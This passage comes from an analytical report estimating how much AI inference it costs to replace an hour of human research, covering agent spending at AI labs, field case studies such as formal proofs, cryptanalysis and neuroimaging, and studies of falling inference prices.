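These rough figures are the only ones in this report that come close to a cost per researcher-hour for a whole research organisation. At Steinberger's average price, they correspond to 70 to 280 million tokens per hour, or fewer for a model with more expensive tokens. By comparison, successful runs on METR's software tasks cost only a few dollars per human hour.

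People answering a hypothetical question may say 40% without thinking about which colleagues would leave. Some may have compared frontier agents with older agents rather than with no agents, in which case all of OpenAI's agents together add more than 5.3 hours. The METR rows combine one company's spending with another's progress because the published results don't include Anthropic's spending per researcher. METR didn't run a controlled experiment either, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam calls that irresponsible for a company that says AI will soon double its pace of progress.

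Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads. Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time, so 26% means about 21 minutes of Claude-led work for every hour of other work, or 2.8 hours for every eight. That is less than any figure in the table, but it leaves out Claude's help with the other 74%. The measure also relies partly on ratings by Claude.

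A share of this kind, unlike running time, goes up only when tasks get done. If Anthropic also published the number of tokens used for the Claude-led tasks, anyone could calculate a conversion factor for them.

### Why is spending rising so fast?

Edelman and Emberson at Epoch AI fitted trend lines whose slope could change at some date, and found that agent use by OpenAI's researchers had recently been doubling roughly every month (Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, gives the result at API prices). The later figures fit that rate, since the rise from $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October is two doublings. But growth was uneven. Willison describes a chart on which the median stayed near $150 in June and July before it jumped, and he guesses that researchers had gained access to GPT-6 Astra.

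Switching to a more expensive model would raise spending even if researchers delegated no more work. From August to October, minimum average spending rose 3.5-fold while running time rose 1.8-fold, so the cost of an agent-hour nearly doubled. Roughly half of the growth came from more running time and half from a higher cost per hour, although this split is uncertain because it comes from comparing two minimums.

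Johnston and colleagues measured earlier growth in tokens, so price changes can't explain it. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the number of tokens that models generated each month for the median OpenAI researcher grew more than 50-fold, doubling every five to six weeks. For the median employee in a legal role, it grew 13-fold. By June, the top 1% of Codex's daily users at OpenAI regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day by using many agents at once.

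An hour of research may not take more inference than before, because any given task probably takes fewer attempts. The success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% in March to 35% in October, which cuts the attempts per success from 7.7 to 2.9. On two-to-four-hour tasks it rose from 23% to 46%, which halves the attempts. Part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing better tasks to delegate, as The Rundown AI notes, and an attempt may use more tokens than it did in March.

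The average cost across all tasks can still rise. Suppose an agent used to do ten researcher-hours of easy work a week at $5 an hour. A better model does the same work for $3 an hour, and the researcher now also gives it ten hours of harder work at $100 an hour. The average cost rises from $5 to about $52 an hour, even though every task has become cheaper or newly possible. Something like this seems to be happening at OpenAI. In January, its researchers used agents mainly to write research and infrastructure code. By August, they also used them heavily for technical help and for monitoring runs. Outside OpenAI too, the share of individual Codex users who requested at least one task that would take a human more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

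Some signs suggest that the agents get more research done. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though the company's computing power had also grown a lot. Researchers ask each other for technical support less often, and one team stopped holding its help sessions. The people OpenAI interviewed said that humans came up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but that Codex helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

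Some of the spending is surely waste. The same interviewees complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgement. An optimised version of Steinberger's set-up would have cost about $300,000 instead of $1.3 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*. OpenAI covers the cost. The heaviest users at OpenAI spend about ten times as much as the median researcher, but no published evidence shows that they get ten times as much done.

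The growth seems to come mainly from more work on harder tasks, though waste also seems to be a substantial part of total usage. The survey can't separate the two because it measures the agents' total value, not the value added by the last $1,000 of daily spending. OpenAI could estimate the waste by halving the inference budgets of some randomly chosen teams for a month and comparing their progress with that of the other teams. If the teams with less inference did almost as well, the amount needed would be close to half of recorded usage.

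Monthly doubling can't last long, whatever the cause. It would multiply spending by 4,096 in a year, while the world's capacity to run agents would grow less than fivefold at the recent rate. If 1,000 researchers at a company each used $3,260 of inference a day, they would use $1.2 billion a year at list prices. Five more doublings would bring that to $38 billion. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic was spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year on all its compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

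## How much does the requirement differ between fields and kinds of work?

Token use varies widely even among tasks of the same kind. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models work on the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified, four times each. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical chat about code, mainly because they sent their whole history back to the model at every step. Input tokens made up most of the cost, even with caching.

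Averaged over all models and runs, the problem that used the most tokens took about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest. When the same model attempted a problem four times, the run with the most tokens used about twice as many as the run with the fewest on average, and up to 30 times as many. The extra tokens rarely helped: accuracy rose slightly from the run with the fewest tokens to the run with the second fewest, then levelled off. In the high-token runs, agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files.

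Some models also use far more tokens than others on problems they can't solve. All eight models solved the same 230 problems and failed the same 100. GPT-5 used under half a million extra tokens per problem on the failed group compared with the solved group, while Kimi-K2 used about 2 million extra.

The time a task takes a person is a poor predictor of how many tokens an agent will use on it. Bai and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.32 between experts' time estimates and token use. Of the problems that experts expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% took more tokens than the average problem expected to take over an hour. That 6.7% therefore took at least four times as many tokens per estimated human hour as the average long problem. Some of the mismatch probably comes from errors in the estimates, since METR's contractors needed up to 84 minutes for problems in the shortest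 category.

The agents couldn't predict their own token use either. Their forecasts had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use and were usually too low. Two older Claude models used more than twice as many tokens on the forecast as on the task itself. A company can use an average conversion factor to budget for a thousand repairs, but it can't use that average to budget for a single repair.

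### Neuroimaging

In *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Brain Researcher, a set of tools and rules for agents that analyse brain scans, on several research questions. They report token use for one project, which looked for links between brain connectivity and behaviour in a dataset on cocaine addiction. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran 36 versions of the analysis with different brain maps, limits on head movement and statistical corrections, and none of the five expected links held up.

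The project took six days and cost about $140 at list prices. The agent wrote 0.89 million tokens, stored 19.9 million in the cache and reread 180.2 million from it.

Afterwards, a researcher on the project estimated that the system had saved about three months compared with setting up and running all 36 versions by hand. At 160 working hours a month, this comes to 420,000 tokens, or $0.29, per human hour. The three-month estimate is one person's guess, though, and without the agent the researcher might have run only a few versions. Chen and colleagues didn't measure how much time people spent on the project.

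### Formal mathematics

*AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) introduces AIProver, which translates a written theorem and its proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check the proof. AIProver can work alone or as a specialist tool for a general coding agent. The researchers tested it on 771 theorems and counted a theorem as solved if at least one of four attempts was correct. The last column below divides the cost of all four attempts by the share solved, so it is an upper limit on the cost for a user who stops at the first success.

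| System | Cost per attempt | Solved within four attempts | Cost per solved theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIProver alone | $0.32 | 36.7% | up to $3.49 |
| With Codex | $0.85 | 62.4% | up to $5.45 |
| With Claude Code | $1.55 | 79.8% | up to $7.77 |

AIProver alone costs the least per solved theorem, but it leaves almost two thirds of the theorems unsolved. The success rate also varies by area of mathematics. AIProver with Claude Code solved 95% of the theorems in algebra but 71% of those in logic and related areas.

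The main results don't include how long the work takes humans. If a Lean specialist needed eight hours per theorem, the version with Claude Code would cost up to $0.97 per hour of human work.

Jana and colleagues also mention a far larger project, in which Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days and wrote 6 billion tokens. Even at a million output tokens per human hour, those tokens would have to replace 6,000 hours of human work, or about three years for one person. Mathematicians supplied the formal statements of what Claude had to prove and stayed involved.

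### Cryptography

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers can't forge. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how several agents running Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that halves HAWK's effective key size. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. One researcher, not an expert in this kind of cryptography, gave occasional guidance.

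Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the attack, but nobody knows how many hours they spent looking. If the attack replaced as much work as Binder assumes for an average mathematics paper, 710 hours, it cost $141 per human hour, close to the $150 hourly wage that METR assumed for the NanoGPT speedrun. If it replaced ten years of one expert's work, it cost about $5 per hour. According to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, the attack extends well-known tools and needs no fundamentally new mathematics. An expert who tried the right tools might therefore have found it in much less than ten years.

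The $100,000 also covers only the work that succeeded. Anthropic found only limited improvements on the known attacks against three other algorithms, and its announcement doesn't give the cost of that work.

### Genomics

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had found a previously unknown group of enzymes in DNA data. The group resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that researchers had about 950 agents search a huge DNA database. The search took 21 hours, or about 20,000 agent-hours if every agent ran throughout.

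Darth Sahara (2026), in *Anthropic объявила о первом открытии, сделанном её биолабораторией*, puts the total at 210 million tokens, or about 220,000 per agent. A model could write that many in 75 minutes at 50 tokens per second. Unless the total leaves out text the agents reread, they must have spent most of the 21 hours waiting for other programs or not running at all. At Claude Fable 5.2's output price, 210 million tokens would cost at most $8,400. At the minimum of $71 per agent-hour calculated for OpenAI in October, 20,000 agent-hours would cost $1.4 million.

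There is no figure for how long this search would take a person. Nobody yet knows what the enzymes do, so it is also unclear how much research the discovery is worth.

### Do these fields really differ?

The table also includes the program that extracted data on concrete from publications. It is the closest case to chemistry with a recorded human time. Comparable figures for physics and social science are hard to find.

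| Work | Inference cost | Human time | Cost per human hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data on concrete, one publication | $1.17 | 21.6 minutes (recorded) | $3.25 |
| Neuroimaging, 36 versions of an analysis | $140 | 480 hours (one user's guess) | $0.29 |
| Formal proof, AIProver with Claude Code | up to $7.77 | 8 hours (assumed) | up to $0.97 |
| Attack on HAWK | $100,000 | 710 hours (assumed) | $141 |
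| Enzyme search | up to $8,400 | unknown | unknown |

The cost per human hour varies almost 500-fold, but the human times are so uncertain that most of this variation may not be real. If the attack on HAWK replaced ten years of work and the guess at human time for neuroimaging was ten times too high, the two would cost about $5 and $3 per human hour. The table therefore can't show that cryptography needs more inference per hour than neuroimaging. Differences between kinds of work within a field are easier to establish, because some of them don't depend on a guess about human time.

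### Cheap checks

Anthropic also used Claude to improve an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. This cost about $100,000 too, and Claude wrote a billion tokens. Researchers couldn't check this attack by running it, as they could with the attack on HAWK, because it requires 2^105 encrypted messages, far more than anyone could collect. Two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

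People spent several hundred hours in total learning the necessary cryptography, checking the result and writing the paper. At $150 an hour, 300 hours would cost $45,000, nearly half as much as the inference. A specialist would have needed less time to learn, but would still have had to check the argument by hand.

A check that takes little compute also lets an agent discard its own failures, so it can turn more tokens into more successes, provided the check tests the right thing. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the formal theorem means the same as the original. In Jana and colleagues' tests, Claude Code without AIProver produced Lean code that compiled for 92% of the theorems, but a complete proof of the right theorem for only 42%. They used two other models to judge whether the meanings matched, which takes more compute than running Lean and is less reliable.

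Neuroimaging has no comparable test. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which 70 teams analysed the same brain data with 70 different workflows and reached substantially different conclusions. In one of Chen and colleagues' own projects, on schizophrenia, an agent counted statistically significant results as support for a hypothesis even when the effect was the opposite of the one predicted. Brain Researcher's automatic review missed the mistake, and a person found it by reading the code and results.

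The same difference may help explain why OpenAI's agents do so much better at checking training runs than at complex tasks involving inference code.

### Reading and experiments

Reading-heavy work can use many tokens without much new reasoning. The neuroimaging agent processed about 225 input tokens for every token it wrote, and input made up more than 90% of its bill. Its output alone would have cost $13. Comparing it with a mathematics agent by total tokens would make neuroimaging look much more demanding than it is, because most of its tokens came from cheap rereading.

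A conversion factor also covers only the part of the work that consists of text or code. The neuroimaging agent started with processed scans of 138 people, and others had done the recruiting and scanning. If analysis took a quarter of the hours in such a study, people would still have to do the other three quarters of the work even if inference were free.

In other fields, the agent can run the experiments, but they may cost more than its tokens, as in Safdar and Saadeldin's ten-week study of image recognition.

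Protein design needs even more computing power. Anthropic had Claude design binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude could use up to 12,500 H100-hours in a 48-hour session, mostly to run specialised design programs. At $2 per chip-hour, the maximum would cost $25,000, not counting Claude's own tokens. Designing a binder from scratch has taken engineers months per target, though this too is probably calendar time.

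Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that, across 15 targets, more than 20% of the designs worked. For individual targets, the share ranged from 0 to 90%. The compute needed per working protein therefore varies even within this one task, and it is undefined for a target with no successes.

### Where more tokens don't yet help

All these examples come from work that AI systems managed to do. Epoch AI also tests models on its own staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and people grade the results. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models scored 65% on average in October 2026. They point out that most benchmarks cover only work that is easy to grade. Conversion factors have the same bias, because researchers can calculate them only where they can recognise success.

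*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82% in November, but none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. The conversion factor at that standard is therefore undefined. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, so that task has a conversion factor if a contractor's work is good enough.

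A draft that falls short can still save time if a person finishes it. If an employee needs three hours to fix a draft of a ten-hour task, each hour of the original work takes 18 minutes of human time plus the inference. But fixing the draft may be the hardest part of the work. Hong found that models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so a model might not choose well among ten of its own attempts.

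If the model tends to prefer the worse of its attempts, having it judge them several times and take a vote wouldn't help. If a single judgement picks the worse of two drafts 70% of the time, a majority of five independent judgements picks it 84% of the time.

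## How fast is the inference requirement falling?

Estimates of the cost of matching an hour of research go out of date within months. GPT-5.6 Luna matched o3's 75% score on GPQA Diamond less than 18 months later, for $0.0004 a question instead of $0.30. Roodman and Bye calculate this as a 725-fold drop.

A drop like this can come from shorter reasoning, a smaller model, cheaper chips or a lower profit margin. The cause matters to a forecaster because a company that owns its chips can run more AI researchers if each needs less computation, but not if the company merely charges its customers less.

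### Four factors in one price

The price of a researcher-hour is the product of four numbers:

> tokens per researcher-hour × FLOP per token × hardware cost per FLOP × (price ÷ hardware cost)

The last number is the provider's markup. A gross margin of 50% means the price is twice the cost. The table gives a hypothetical example that starts with an H100 that rents for $2 an hour and runs at 15% of its peak speed.

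| Factor | First year | Second year | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per researcher-hour | 400,000 | 200,000 | 2-fold |
| FLOP per token | 200 billion | 100 billion | 2-fold |
| Hardware cost per 10^18 FLOP | $3.70 | $2.60 | 1.4-fold |
| Price ÷ hardware cost | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3-fold |
| Price per researcher-hour | $0.59 | $0.08 | 7.6-fold |

Each factor falls by half or less, but together they reduce the price 7.6-fold. The computation required falls only fourfold, which is the relevant figure for estimating how many AI researchers a company could run on its existing chips.

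The first two factors also trade off against each other. According to MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, models trained with more compute score higher at any given number of tokens. Such models are usually larger, so a developer can cut the tokens per task by using a model that needs more FLOP per token, and the total compute per task may not fall.

### Prices at a fixed benchmark score

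The best-known estimates come from the Epoch AI study *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Adamczewski, 2025), which covers six benchmarks. For each score that was once a record, Adamczewski listed the models that later matched it at a new lowest price per token, then fitted an exponential trend to those prices. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold.

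In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond and cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, Microsoft's small model Phi 4 scored 53% at $0.12 per million tokens. The fitted trend shows the price of matching GPT-4's score falling 40-fold per year.

Some of the trends rest on very little data, because only four models were needed to fit a trend. The price of matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the same exam fell from $6.00 per million tokens in June 2024 to $0.18 in February 2025, a 33-fold fall in under eight months, or about 260-fold a year if the pace had continued. The study also leaves out reasoning models, whose long traces make the price per token misleading. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a later article from the same organisation, calls the study less than ideal evidence in a footnote, both for this reason and because it is probably unusually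 vulnerable to models tuned to benchmarks.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, avoided the first problem by multiplying each model's token use by its token prices, which gives the cost of running the whole benchmark. They then estimated how the cost of reaching a given score changed from April 2024 to November 2025, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. The cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold a year on a set of competition mathematics problems. It fell 4.7-fold a year on the software problems of SWE-bench Verified, but that estimate uses only 13 data points, and its 90% interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a slight rise.

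The 2026 figures are higher. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, used five benchmarks and found that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen 13-fold per year since 2023. Roodman and Bye's summary gives 16- to 19-fold for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games. It also shows that the cost falls 75-fold a year just after models first reach a score, but 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability. In August 2026, CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* put the cost of a given level of ability at about a thirtieth of what it had been a year earlier.

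Studies of the whole market find much slower declines. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses 21,024 posted prices to build the kind of price index that statistical agencies use for other goods. It finds that the price of a given model fell by about 10% a year over 2025 and 2026, while prices halved with quality held constant.

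| Study | What it tracks | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|
| Adamczewski | Token price of the cheapest model at a given score | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark at a given score | 5- to 12-fold |
| Roodman | Lowest cost of reaching a given score | 13-fold |
| CatalystNeuro | Cost per task at a given level of ability | about 30-fold |
| Zhu | Token prices across the market, adjusted for quality | 2.1-fold |
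| Du | Token prices within a price tier | 1.6- to 1.9-fold |

Much of the gap between Roodman's and Zhu's estimates probably arises because Roodman tracks the cheapest way to reach a given score, while Zhu tracks all models on sale. When Gundlach and colleagues included models that were not the best value, their estimate for GPQA Diamond dropped from 5.3-fold to 3.8-fold. *AI智力进入大降价时代* (2026), a Chinese article by 爱范儿 on Epoch AI's results, points out that buyers don't look for the cheapest model for every task. A laboratory that reruns the same analysis with whichever model is now cheapest can expect something like Roodman's rate, while one that stays with the same model saves about 10% a year.

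### How much comes from better algorithms?

Gundlach and colleagues also tried to isolate technical progress. Anyone can run an open model, so its providers compete on price and can't charge much more than their costs. The price trend for open models should therefore leave out most changes in profit margins. Dividing it by the fall in hardware prices, about 30% a year, leaves the contribution of algorithms. Applied to their two larger datasets, this gives

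> GPQA Diamond: 5.3 ≈ 1.43 (hardware) × 3.2 (algorithms) × 1.15 (competition)
>
> Competition mathematics: 11.7 ≈ 1.43 (hardware) × 3.3 (algorithms) × 2.5 (competition)

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithms cut the cost about threefold a year. Their estimates from the two benchmarks agree closely partly by luck, since the 90% intervals run from 1.5 to 6.8 and from 1.4 to 7.9. Among all open models, rather than just the best-value ones, the cost of a given GPQA score fell no faster than hardware prices. The paper also cites an experiment in which energy efficiency improved 3.1-fold on fixed hardware between 2023 and 2025, or about 1.8-fold a year if the gain took two years.

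The threefold estimate combines fewer tokens per task, fewer FLOP per token and better use of each chip. Speculative decoding, for example, makes better use of chips by having a small model draft the next few tokens and the large model check them all at once. Epoch AI estimates that this lets the same chips produce 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens, though it doesn't reduce the large model's FLOP per token.

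The clearest evidence on FLOP per token comes from open models, whose sizes are public. In Epoch AI's price data, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters scored 45% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, in 2023. By September 2024, a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters scored 64%. The computation per token more than halved while the score rose. Developers can achieve this by distillation, training a small model to imitate the reasoning of a large one.

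### One score, two models

FrontierMath is a rare case where token counts were recorded. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on it. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting needed about 5 million, according to Epoch AI. The token count fell 8.6-fold in eight months, but the cost fell only about threefold because each GPT-5.2 token cost about three times as much.

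At that pace, the cost would fall fivefold in a year and the number of tokens 25-fold. A forecast based only on token counts would greatly exaggerate the saving, and one based only on token prices would show AI becoming more expensive. OpenAI hasn't published the size of either model, so outsiders can't tell how much the computation fell. Models can also learn to reason more briefly without becoming more expensive per token. Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.

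### Did scarce chips raise prices in 2026?

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of a given size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens was growing about tenfold. It expected the price of tokens from large models to rise. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand for AI chips as higher than supply.

The best models did become more expensive per token. A million output tokens cost $10 with GPT-5, $30 with GPT-5.5 and $50 with GPT-6 Astra. In earlier years, better models had often been cheaper. GPT-4o, for example, cost between a sixth and a quarter as much as GPT-4 had at launch. But the newer models may be larger, so scarcity may not be why they cost more.

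Prices of existing models are a better test. They have drifted down in Zhu's index, and Anthropic made cached input much cheaper in September. Companies seem to have rationed use instead. Anthropic reduced its subscribers' quotas during peak hours, and DeepSeek charges twice as much then. A smaller quota for the same monthly fee is effectively a price rise, but it doesn't appear in lists of token prices. So scarcity probably made inference more expensive for some users, but the cost of a fixed task still fell.

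Shrinking profit margins can't explain a long decline in prices. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's margin is about 50% and that the developer of the open model Kimi K2.6 sells close to cost. If OpenAI gave up its whole margin, its prices would halve once. Nils Lehr, in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, suggests that investors may be covering AI companies' losses. In that case, prices could have fallen further than costs and might rise again when the subsidy ends.

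### Why spending per task still rises

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the cost of reaching a given score fell. Both can happen because the best model is usually solving problems that no model could solve the year before. The table illustrates this with an invented benchmark on which the cost of each score falls sevenfold a year while the cost of the record score rises fivefold.

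| Score | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $100 (record) | $14 | $2 |
| 80% | not possible | $500 (record) | $71 |
| 90% | not possible | not possible | $2,500 (record) |

After two years, a user who is content with a score of 60% spends a fiftieth as much as before, while a user who always wants the record score spends 25 times as much.

Epoch AI explains that part of the rise comes from longer reasoning, because harder tasks often need more steps. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran o3 at high effort on the ARC puzzles. Gundlach and colleagues found that GPQA Diamond scores improved only about half as fast when they held the cost of running the benchmark fixed. Zhu found that the price per completed task has stopped falling, because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices fell.

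The rest comes from longer tasks, which also replace more human hours, so the cost per researcher-hour need not rise. On METR's tasks, time horizons grew just as fast with a cost cap as without one.

### What benchmarks get wrong

All the estimates of fast decline depend on benchmark scores, which developers can raise without making a model more useful. Some train on the questions by accident, and others use what they know about a test to choose their training data. Epoch AI notes that such practices seem to have become more common since 2024, which is also when the fastest price declines in its data began. When Zhu removed the benchmarks with signs of leaked answers, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the estimated price trend changed by two thirds.

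Small models may benefit most. Phi 4 is the last and cheapest model in 9 of the 21 trends in Adamczewski's data. It matched GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond and beat it on a mathematics test. But it was rated below the older GPT-4 Turbo in Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one. If buyers care about the differences those people noticed, Phi 4 isn't a cheaper substitute for GPT-4o, and the trends that end with it are too steep.

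Prices are a particular problem for agents because Gundlach and colleagues had no historical prices for cached input and had to use current ones. Their estimate for software tasks therefore misses any change in the price of cached input.

Nobody has a long series of costs for real research tasks, and this is the biggest gap in the evidence. The benchmarks behind the estimates are mostly exams, puzzles and games, with answers that a program can mark. To fill the gap, a laboratory could have the cheapest adequate model redo the same thirty of its finished analyses every quarter. It would log every token and have scientists grade the results blind. After two years it would have a better estimate of how fast the inference requirement for research is falling than any of these studies provide. The grading would cost far more than the inference, which may be why no one has done it.

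### A range for the annual decline

The lowest available price for a fixed benchmark score falls about 5- to 13-fold a year. If hardware and competition contributed as much to Roodman's 13-fold decline as they did to the decline in Gundlach and colleagues' data, the chip time needed on the same hardware fell 4- to 8-fold a year. Including Gundlach and colleagues' own estimate of threefold widens the range to 3- to 8-fold.

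Research tasks probably get cheaper more slowly, because no developer tunes a small model to a particular laboratory's analyses. A reasonable guess is that the price of inference falls 3- to 10-fold a year for work that models already do well and that someone can check. The rate is much less certain for work that has only just become possible. For example, Anthropic's attack on HAWK cost about $100,000. A year later, an equally hard attack would cost about $1,300 if the price fell 75-fold, and $20,000 if it fell fivefold.

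These rates don't apply to the hours people spend instructing and checking a model. In the ecology re-analysis, each researcher-hour cost $0.35 in inference on DeepSeek's model and $15 in a scientist's time. If inference became ten times cheaper, the total would fall 2%, from $15.35 to $15.04.
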